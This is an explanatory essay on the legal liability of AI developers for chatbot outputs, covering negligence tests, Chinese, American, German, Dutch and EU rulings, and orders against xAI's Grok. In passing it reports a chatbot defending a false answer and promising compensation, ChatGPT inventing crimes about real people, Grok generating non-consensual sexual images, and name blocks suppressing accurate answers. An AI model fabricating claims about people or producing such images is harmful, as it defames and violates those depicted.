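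### The Learned Hand test

The best-known American method for deciding which precautions are enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges in New York Harbor, and the barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge below the waterline. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have reported the leak in time for nearby boats to pump out the water. Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner shared the blame because it should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

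Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Someone who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so lawyers usually compare B with the expected harm that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose the shop belongs to a large chain, and the claimant says the chain should have put a filter on its chatbot to catch dangerous advice about chemicals. The figures below are invented.

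| Input | Figure | Can a court measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about cleaning each year | 1,000,000 | Usually, from the chatbot's logs |
| Share of those answers that are dangerous | 1 in 10,000 | Roughly, if experts can rerun the same version of the model |
| Share of dangerous answers that injure someone | 1 in 50 | Rarely, because people who ignore the advice, or only cough a little, seldom report it |
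| Average loss per injury | $80,000 | Roughly for medical bills and lost wages, rarely for pain or death |
| Share of dangerous answers the filter would catch | 75% | Roughly, though the result depends on which questions the testers choose |
| Cost of running the filter | $30,000 a year | Usually, from invoices |
| Cost of blocking harmless answers | $30,000 a year (10,000 answers at $3 each) | Rarely, because nobody knows what a missing answer was worth to a customer |

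Without the filter, the chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a year, which injure two people and cause $160,000 of harm. The filter would prevent 75% of that, or $120,000, at a total cost of $60,000. The chain was therefore careless not to use it.

A second, stricter filter might catch 20 of the remaining 25 dangerous answers. That would prevent another $32,000 of harm, but if the filter also blocked 50,000 more harmless answers, it would cost customers $150,000. Reasonable care doesn't require the second filter, so a chain can use only the first without being negligent, even though it can expect to injure somebody about once every two years.

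These conclusions depend heavily on the figures that courts are least able to measure. If one dangerous answer in 200 injured someone, instead of one in 50, the first filter would prevent only $30,000 of harm and the chain could reasonably leave it out. Hand wrote in 1940 that such factors hardly ever allow a numerical estimate. American judges usually ask juries to consider how a reasonable person would act, instead of giving them a formula.

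The test is still useful because it requires the claimant to name a precaution. If the claimant says the chain should have filtered answers about bleach, a court can compare the cost and effect of that filter, even if the figures are rough. It can't make that comparison for a general complaint that the chatbot should have been safer.

### The campus that didn't exist

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court that specialises in online disputes, decided how much care a developer must take over false answers. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, on 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the campus did not exist.

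When the user told the chatbot it was wrong, it repeated that the campus was real and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information proved false. After he showed it admissions information from the university's website, it said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that had developed the model and ran the app. He argued that the false answer had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation.

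The judgment is unpublished. The fullest English account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. It reports that the court gave several reasons why the promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make legally binding declarations, so the chatbot could not make one for itself. It was also not the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not programmed it to offer compensation, and the user could not reasonably rely on such an offer, because a model's answers are uncertain and based on probabilities.

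The result could be different under this reasoning if a company does use a chatbot to make commitments. In the Singapore cryptocurrency case, two trading firms had to honour contracts that their programs made, because both had chosen to trade that way. If the hardware shop lets its chatbot approve refunds of up to $50, a customer can reasonably believe an offer of $30. An offer of 100,000 yuan from a chatbot with no role in handling complaints is much less believable.

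For the false answer itself, the court held that the chatbot was a service, as the Chinese government's interim measures on generative AI describe it, so the user had to prove fault. If it had been a product, the company could have been strictly liable for defects. The court reasoned that generative AI lacks the standardised, stable and inspectable quality of a product, and that strict liability would overburden developers and slow innovation. Sixth Tone also reports that the court did not consider generating such content a high-risk activity and thought that developers have limited ability to control the answers.

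The point about quality is only partly right. Nobody can inspect an answer before the model generates it, but a developer can ask the model 10,000 questions about universities and count the errors. The error rate is a fairly stable measure of quality, like the failure rate of a batch of light bulbs. The court's point about limited control is stronger for a general chatbot, because users ask about so many subjects that the developer can't check every possible fact.

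Because control varies with the kind of content, the court set different duties for different risks:

- For illegal or harmful content, developers have a strict duty to review what the model generates.
- For ordinary inaccuracy, they must take the technical measures that are customary in the industry, so that the service is about as reliable as the market average. They don't have to guarantee that every answer is true.
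- For services that affect life or mental health, such as medical advice, counselling or emotional companionship, they must meet higher technical requirements and take special safety measures.

Developers must also tell users prominently that the answers come from AI and may be wrong. They must add a clear warning at a suitable point in the conversation when a question concerns someone's physical safety or property.

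The company had met these duties. It showed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the app, had completed the government's security filings, and gave evidence of several layers of safeguards. Sixth Tone reports that the false information did not affect the user's later decisions, so he had also suffered no actual harm. The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect, although Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026.

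The customer who asked about mould would have a better claim under these rules than the man who asked about a campus. A question about cleaning chemicals concerns physical safety, so a general notice on the welcome page might not be enough. Character.AI, the app in the Garcia case, would presumably need the extra safeguards for emotional companionship.

One weakness of a duty to match the market average is that the whole market may be careless. Hand dealt with this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios lost the barges they were towing in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a cheap precaution. According to reports of its ruling, the Hangzhou court did not ask whether the usual accuracy measures were good enough,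 and it had little reason to, since nobody was harmed.

### When a developer has to block an output

Chinese courts have been stricter in cases about Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court issued a judgment that Linklaters' *China: First AI output copyright infringement case* describes as the country's first on copyright infringement by AI-generated content. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that the defendant's platform generated pictures of Ultraman when users typed his name. The court held that the platform had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character, and ordered the company to adopt technical measures that would stop users generating infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan.

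The judges also faulted the platform for giving people no way to complain, not warning users about infringement, and not clearly labeling its AI-generated pictures. These precautions are cheap, and a company can take them even if it rents its model from someone else, as this one did.

The second dispute concerned a platform where users could upload pictures of Ultraman, train small models on them and share those models. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform in September 2024, and an appeal court upheld the ruling on 30 December. According to Hogan Lovells, the first court accepted that the platform had not itself created or distributed the infringing pictures, but found it liable for contributing to its users' infringement because it had not taken reasonable care. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* notes that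 the platform argued its training service was neutral technology with many lawful uses, but still had to pay 30,000 yuan.

The Guangzhou court treated the platform as an infringer in its own right, while the Hangzhou courts held the other platform responsible for failing to prevent infringement by others. But both platforms could have recognised the problem in advance, because Ultraman is famous, his name is an obvious search term, and a platform can look at the models its users share. No comparable search term would have identified the invented campus.

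Ivy Liang concludes from the Hangzhou cases that a provider with more control and more commercial benefit owes a higher duty. Control explains the results better than profit, because the developer of the university chatbot presumably hoped to make money too. The Hand test also supports these results, because looking for one well-known character takes little effort, whereas the burden of checking every answer on every subject would exceed the harm from the false answers.

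The law also treats the two kinds of output differently, however hard each is to prevent. Chinese rules prohibit infringing content but require only that developers improve accuracy, so a false statement about a campus is not unlawful in itself. But a false statement that someone is a criminal can be defamatory, which was the issue in the leading American case.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group on whose board he sat. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT said it could not open it. He kept asking, and it eventually generated a summary in which the foundation accused its treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzling its money. Walters was a radio host who had never been its treasurer,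 and the real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Gwinnett County, Georgia. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that the court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. But on 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three separate grounds.

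The first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists the warnings he had seen. ChatGPT had told him that it could not access the internet and had no knowledge past a certain date, and OpenAI's terms said that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Riehl also knew from experience that it could invent things.

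These facts make the ruling a poor guide to how well a warning works for less experienced readers. The Munich court gave no weight to users' general awareness of AI errors when it ruled on Google's overviews. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that suits of this kind are pointless if disclaimers are enough to prevent defamation. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight once people trust AI more. A disclaimer also helps the reader more than the person defamed, since Walters could not protect himself by reading a warning on Riehl's screen.

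Cason's second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. In Georgia an ordinary claimant must show at least that the publisher was negligent, meaning that it did not use the skill and care normal in its profession. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not dispute this. Cason counted OpenAI's warnings as further evidence of care. She also held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or knew that it was probably circulating falsehoods.

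Walters's lawyer argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, he told Judge Cason that a "prudent man" would not release software that invents falsehoods about people. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Walters's theory would make a developer liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which would be strict liability.

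Her answer is right about the argument Walters made. Newspapers also know that they will print some errors, and nobody thinks that publishing a newspaper is negligent. But releasing a model isn't always reasonable. Under the Hand test, a developer could be careless to release a model whose errors do more harm than the model does good. To prove that, a claimant would need to estimate the benefits and harms of an entire product, which courts are badly placed to assess. A developer could also be careless to release a model before taking a cheap precaution, which is a more manageable claim. For example, Walters could have argued that OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT not to summarise a document it had just said it could not open. He would have needed an expert to explain how, at what cost and with what side effects, and he had none.

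Goldman also objects to relying on industry standards because a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard itself and so will nearly always meet it. Smaller developers may not be able to afford the same work. The case of the tugs without radios raised the same problem of an industry setting its own standard. Evidence that a developer leads its industry is relevant, but a claimant should be able to answer it with evidence that a better method was available and cheap.

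The third ground was that Walters had suffered no damage, as he admitted at his deposition. He couldn't claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. His lawyer told Law.com after the ruling that they were considering their options, and Tedone's review a year later mentions no appeal.

*Walters* and the Hangzhou campus case are the two clearest wins for developers in hallucination cases. Neither claimant lost anything, and in both cases someone noticed the error before anyone acted on it. The courts therefore had little harm to weigh against the burden of better precautions. They would have much more to weigh if a claimant had suffered a physical injury such as lung damage.

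### Strict liability in the European Union

Under the European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Products placed on the market before that date remain under the 1985 directive.

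The manufacturer's care can still matter indirectly, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. People can't reasonably expect a chatbot never to make a mistake, so a court will have to decide how many dangerous answers make it defective. A developer can't win just by showing that it worked hard, but the court may look at what other developers have achieved. Under the directive, though, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

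The directive's statement that a manufacturer should remain liable for unexpected behaviour appears only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. The article only lists a product's ability to keep learning after sale as one circumstance among several. Courts use recitals to interpret articles, but recitals are not binding on their own, so a developer could still argue that unexpected behaviour is not automatically a defect.

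Most language models change when the developer issues a new version rather than by learning continuously from their users, so the rules on updates will probably matter more. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence isn't available if the defect was caused by software within the manufacturer's control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer remains in control as long as it can supply updates.

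An update creates a new product in law if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Liability normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, but the ten years start again after such a change. A chatbot launched in November 2026 and greatly altered in 2027 would probably also come under the new rules.

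Manufacturers still have a defence if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is often called the state-of-the-art or development risk defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer knew. It includes knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, so if researchers discover a flaw a year after release and the developer can still update the model, the defence will probably fail for later injuries. Member states may remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

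This defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. Developers have known for years that language models hallucinate, so a developer can't rely on the defence by explaining that no known method eliminates the problem. That explanation helped developers win in Hangzhou and Georgia, but under the directive it would help only on the earlier question of how much safety people can expect.

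The directive also helps claimants with proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for instance a rule requiring it to keep logs
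- the harm came from an obvious malfunction during normal use, such as a glass bottle exploding

A claimant relying on the separate presumption for technically complex cases needn't explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make proof difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's exclusion of mere information remains an obstacle for the shop's customer. But if a court treats the chatbot as unsafe software, the developer could not rely on its disclaimer or on a contract term limiting its liability. A third party's contribution to the harm would not reduce what the developer owes, although the customer's own carelessness might.

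### Opaque models and English law

English law mostly keeps the negligence approach for software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 applies existing principles to unintended harms. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

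The taskforce's discussion of breach is more cautious than this, which sounds close to strict liability. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that a court would examine whether the defendant chose and tested the system sensibly and whether the defendant should have used AI at all, with industry guidance and expert evidence as a "useful yardstick". For a trained model, the court would concentrate on the data the developer used and the tests it ran. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would go wrong.

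Some defendants cannot satisfy their duty by choosing a supplier carefully. A hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, so it remains responsible for proper treatment even if it hires someone else to provide part of it. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust that uses another company's AI tool for diagnosis cannot escape liability by blaming a defect on the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing AI to be used.

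The standard of care can also require a company to use AI. The taskforce gives the example of a solicitor who never advises a client to consider an AI tool to review a huge number of documents. This is consistent with the Hand test, under which leaving out a cheap tool, whether a radio or a language model, is a failure of care if the tool prevents expensive mistakes.

The taskforce expects causation to be harder to establish. According to the Law Gazette, it warned that "liability gaps" may appear when claimants cannot prove how an autonomous system reached a decision. Rerunning the system with and without the missing precaution can help, but the claimant must still show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm.

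Suppose the shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice in 40 out of 10,000 runs. If a properly trained version would do so in only 10, proper care would prevent 30 of the 40 dangerous answers, or 75%. The customer's answer was probably one of those 30, so the claim succeeds on causation. If the better version would still give dangerous advice in 25 runs, proper care would prevent only 15 of the 40, or 37.5%, and the customer would lose. Every other customer in the same position would also lose, even though proper training would have protected more than a third of them.

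English courts have relaxed the rule in a few areas. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers developed a fatal cancer after several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not show whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. Mandagere reports that the taskforce thinks the opacity of AI "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way", as the House of Lords did in *Fairchild*. On that approach, the customer could win even in the 37.5% case.

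Courts would have good reason to hesitate. They have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow because otherwise any defendant who slightly increased a risk could have to pay for harm it probably didn't cause. Causation is also much easier to study with a language model than with an asbestos cancer. Nobody can test whether a worker would have developed cancer without working for a particular employer, but if the developer has kept the model and a record of the conversation, an expert can rerun it without a particular safeguard.

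The taskforce also discusses material contribution, a separate rule for cases in which several parties' carelessness combined to cause one injury and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. It sees "no reason in principle" why this rule could not apply to AI. If a developer trained the model badly, the shop wrote poor instructions, and together these failures produced the dangerous advice, neither could escape liability by arguing that its own failure wasn't enough to cause the injury. The customer would still have to show that the two failures together made a difference.

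Records may be missing because the defendant failed to keep them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had not measured the noise on its ships, so a worker's widow could not prove exactly how loud it had been. The Court of Appeal held that judges should then view the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. The taskforce suggests doing the same when a developer should have recorded what went into its system and did not. This is similar to the European presumption for missing logs, but it leaves the judge to weigh the evidence and does not automatically shift the burden of proof.

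Whether a company has taken enough precautions therefore depends on where it is sued and what its AI system did.

| Approach | What is sufficient | What is not | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Hand test, United States | Taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent | Following industry custom, if the whole industry omits a cheap precaution | Established, but juries rarely receive it as a formula |
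| Hangzhou campus ruling | For a general chatbot, clear warnings and accuracy measures that match the market average | The same measures for illegal content, health advice or emotional companionship | Final, but not binding on other courts |
| Ultraman rulings, Guangzhou and Hangzhou | Reasonable measures to prevent recognisable infringement | Pointing out that users made the pictures or that the technology has lawful uses | Guangzhou judgment from February 2024; Hangzhou judgment upheld on appeal in December 2024 |
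| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | Strong, unrebutted evidence of work to reduce errors, and repeated warnings to a reader who understood them | Left open for readers who believe a false output and act on it | Trial court's summary judgment from May 2025 |
| EU directive | A product as safe as the public is entitled to expect, or proof that nobody could have discovered the defect | Careful work, warnings or contract terms, if the product is still defective | Applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026; no rulings yet |
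| UK taskforce's statement | Sensible selection, testing and supervision, judged by expert evidence and industry guidance | Blaming a supplier, for defendants with non-delegable duties such as hospitals | Non-binding |

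## Orders to stop: what happens when a developer says it cannot prevent an output

A company can defend itself against a claim for damages by showing that it took reasonable care, even if its chatbot still occasionally gives a dangerous answer. Some claimants want to prevent the answer from ever appearing again, so they ask for an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something, usually backed by a penalty.

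A court that grants an injunction assumes that the defendant can obey it. A newspaper that loses a defamation case can comply by not printing the sentence again. A chatbot composes a new answer every time, so its developer can delete an old answer but is less sure of keeping the same statement out of the next one.

### What compliance could mean

Suppose a court orders the hardware shop to make sure its chatbot never again recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. The shop and the developer have four main options.

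| Measure | How the advice could return | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse questions containing certain words, such as "bleach" | A customer asks only about mould, as the injured customer did | Answers to ordinary questions about bleach |
| Check each answer and hold back those that match a pattern | The model names two brands instead of two chemicals | Some warnings against mixing them |
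| Retrain the model to make the advice less likely | A customer words the question unusually, or a later version loses the training | Little, if the developer does it well |
| Withdraw the chatbot, or its advice on cleaning | It can't, once the feature is off | Everything the feature did |

If retraining cuts the chance of the advice to one in 100,000 and customers ask 200,000 relevant questions a year, the shop should expect about two repeats a year and has only a 14% chance of having none. Adding a filter that catches 99% of what the training misses raises that chance to about 98%. Combining imperfect measures can make a breach unlikely, but only withdrawing the model rules it out, and only if the developer hasn't published the weights.

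The right measure also depends on what the court has forbidden. A filter may be enough if the order concerns a statement. It would not be enough in the GEMA case, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), because a filter would hide the memorised lyrics from users but leave the copies in the model's weights.

### The Hamburg order over a Grok post

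Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly from its own account on the social network X. On 6 August 2025 it posted a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that, according to the post, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact is funded by private donations, according to heise online's news report on the case, *LG Hamburg*.

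On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court banned xAI from making or spreading the claim as it appeared on the Grok account (LG Hamburg, *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025*, case 324 O 461/25). Each breach is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 or detention. The judges held that xAI is responsible for the account's posts, even though an AI wrote them, because it operates the account and adopted the statements by presenting them there. They thought users might even trust the statements more because Grok describes them as based on facts.

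xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on whether the claim was true, and the order records no argument that the company was unable to prevent a repeat. The judges therefore assumed that xAI could obey and never had to rule on a plea that it couldn't.

The order covers only one claim about one association. Munich Regional Court I likewise banned a list of specific claims when it ruled against Google's AI Overviews. But German courts generally extend a ban to statements with the same core meaning, so a filter for Grok's exact words would not be enough. Blocking questions that mention Campact might not work either, because the association came up in a list of several organisations. A crude filter that blocks "Campact" near "federal funds" would also suppress the correct statement that Campact receives none.

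German law is more lenient at the enforcement stage. A court can fine a company for breaching an injunction only if the company was at fault, so xAI could argue that it had done everything it reasonably could and that any repeat of the output was a highly unusual event. It would need evidence of its filters and tests to make that argument.

When heise online asked Grok afterwards whether taxes fund Campact, it correctly answered that they don't, and added that it adjusts its responses to comply with the law. Neither answer shows that xAI changed anything, since Grok may just have found news reports about the case. The order is a preliminary injunction, which xAI could challenge, and the published text lists its finality as unknown.

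A deployer can face the same kind of order with fewer ways to comply. In a German judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the defendant is a beauty-treatment firm whose website chatbot made the disputed statements. The court allowed a further appeal, but the claimant can enforce three bans before the judgment is final if it puts up €10,000 as security for each. A firm like this usually can't retrain the model behind its chatbot, but it can write stricter instructions or take the chatbot off its website.

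### The Amsterdam order over undressed images

A Dutch judge did hear a developer argue that it could not prevent an output. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users could edit images on X with Grok, and many used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is more definite than an estimate from a sample allows.

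The companies limited image generation to paying users in early January and added more safeguards that month. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, thought these did not work and sued xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish subsidiary. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026) sets out what each side told the judge, E.A. Messer.

In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok allowed users to make intimate images of real people without consent. On 9 March, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man, and Grok produced a video of him undressing without checking whether he had consented.

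The companies told Messer that their safeguards made it impossible to generate child sexual abuse material, but also that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible. Messer found these positions inconsistent and noticed that the new measures apparently did not cover Grok's standalone app.

The companies had also repeated Offlimits's prompts and reported that the version of Grok built into X refused them. Messer rightly thought this did not remove the doubt. A model that refuses a request once may accept it the next time, and the test covered only one of the ways to reach Grok.

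The companies hadn't tested prompts that specified a child's age, because making such images is illegal. Messer counted this against their claim that Grok could not produce them. The companies had a real problem, since a developer that tests this safeguard thoroughly may commit a crime whenever it fails. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers run such tests. Without such an exemption, a developer can test its filters on written requests without generating images, but it can't honestly claim to know that the whole system never fails.

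The companies argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. Messer replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. Control matters differently here than in the damages cases, because a court seeking only to stop the harm can give the order to whoever is able to stop it, without first deciding who was at fault.

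Messer prohibited xAI from using an undressing function to generate or distribute sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The Irish subsidiary may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches these bans. A similar prohibition applies to X Corp., but only for images of people living in the Netherlands. xAI must also tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied.

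Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it does not comply. The judgment caps the penalty at €10 million per company, so together they could owe €30 million after 100 days. Summaries by Offlimits and the European Audiovisual Observatory instead mention a single cap of €10 million.

Messer never decided whether a perfect guarantee is possible. According to the judgment, the companies will owe nothing if they really ensure, as they claimed, that Grok cannot produce these images. This reasoning works well against companies that claimed to have solved the problem, but it is a poor answer to a developer that admits from the start that its safeguards will occasionally fail. Such a developer could do careful work and still owe €100,000 for a day on which one image got through.

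Under Dutch law, a court can reduce or lift a penalty if compliance turns out to be impossible. But a company that runs its own model can nearly always comply by switching off the feature. It would have to persuade the court that compliance counts as impossible if the company cannot comply while still offering the feature. The ban on offering Grok through X suggests that Messer would not have accepted that argument.

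The order may also have effects well beyond the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. The order's wording does not go that far, but xAI would find it hard to protect only Dutch residents, because a photograph rarely shows where someone lives. Messer made the interim judgment enforceable immediately, so an appeal would not by itself suspend it.

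### Regulators and facts that OpenAI could not correct

Data-protection authorities heard the same argument earlier, in relation to false statements. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that this would also block all other information about them.

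OpenAI's reply seems too pessimistic. A developer could use separate software to find the person's name next to a date and correct the date if it is wrong. This wouldn't catch every answer, but it would help considerably. Doing this for millions of people would be harder, and OpenAI would have to keep a list of their real birthdays, which is an odd thing for a privacy law to require.

In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The story correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the story. noyb nevertheless asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, because the false information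 might still be in it.

It isn't clear that the model contained anything to delete. A model that reproduces a song has presumably learned it, but a model can generate a false story about a murder without having stored that story. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that language models contain no personal data, so people's rights apply only to the inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said later that year that whether a model contains personal data has to be decided model by model.

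The Austrian authority passed its complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in September 2024, and the commission was still handling it in March 2025. The GDPR gives the commission some leeway because the general duty of accuracy requires only "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. The individual right to correction, however, has no such qualification.

Italy's data-protection authority had already accepted part of OpenAI's argument. In March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI took the service offline in Italy. The authority then set conditions for its return, including that OpenAI let people correct false information about themselves or, if correction was technically impossible, have it erased. OpenAI said correction was impossible for the time being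 and introduced a way to request erasure. ChatGPT came back after about four weeks.

The authority had therefore used withdrawal temporarily and then accepted less than a guarantee. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, but for other failings, including training on personal data without a proper legal basis and lacking age checks. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the decision a year later. The announced violations did not include false statements about people, so the annulment probably leaves open what OpenAI must do about such statements.

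Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers, asked for less. In June 2025 it opened proceedings against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot can hallucinate. In January 2026 it announced that it had closed the case without finding a violation, after DeepSeek committed to clearer and more prominent warnings, including in Italian, and promised to work on reducing hallucinations. By accepting these terms, the authority treated better warnings as possible and the complete elimination of hallucinations as something it could not demand. DeepSeek can be certain of keeping its promise on warnings because it controls whether they appear on the screen. But, as in the Walters case, a warning does little for the person the falsehood is about.

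### Whether a company that cannot comply should withdraw

noyb thinks that a developer's inability to control its system is a reason not to deploy it. If a chatbot can't produce accurate information about individuals, the group argues, nobody should use it to generate such information, because technology has to follow the law. The developer chose to release the product, after all, and the person it defames never agreed to take the risk.

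This argument is strongest for a feature that does little except harm. Few people would miss a function that digitally undresses strangers, so if a company cannot make it safe, a court can reasonably order the company to remove it. The argument is much weaker for a general chatbot. The Hamburg court valued the dispute over Grok's false sentence about Campact's funding at €10,000, and switching Grok off to prevent another such sentence would deprive many users of lawful answers. A developer that can't prevent every error of a certain kind may still be able to prevent 99.9% of them, so courts should ask how often the output would recur and how much harm it would do.

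Opponents of absolute orders argue that no developer can fully comply with them, and that they push companies to block lawful output. ChatGPT provides some evidence for the second point. In late 2024, users noticed that it stopped mid-sentence when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had been in prison for bribery. He was in fact the whistleblower. The block stopped the false story, but it also stopped any accurate account of what Hood had done and affected other people with the same name. No court had ordered the block, so an absolute order with large fines could lead to even broader ones.

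The size of the fine matters because companies usually pay no fine for blocking a lawful output. Suppose a company is fined $500,000 for each unlawful image, and a stricter filter would block 100,000 lawful images for each additional unlawful one it stops. The company would save money by using the filter if each lawful image earned it less than $5.

Minnesota has tried fines on that scale. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bans developers and websites from letting users create realistic images that expose an intimate body part not shown in the original photo of an identifiable person. Companies can face fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), published after xAI's first attempt to stop the law. xAI argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers such tools, according to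 Stan's *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban* (2026). A federal appeals court then blocked the law, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The European Union's own ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December.

Absolute orders demand less in practice than their critics claim, though the critics are right that nobody can guarantee a model's output. German courts fine a company only if it was at fault, and Dutch courts can reduce penalties. A developer still can't know beforehand how lenient a judge will be, so it has some reason to block more outputs than necessary.

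Courts could instead order a company to take specific measures. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether X had done so before adding Grok's features.

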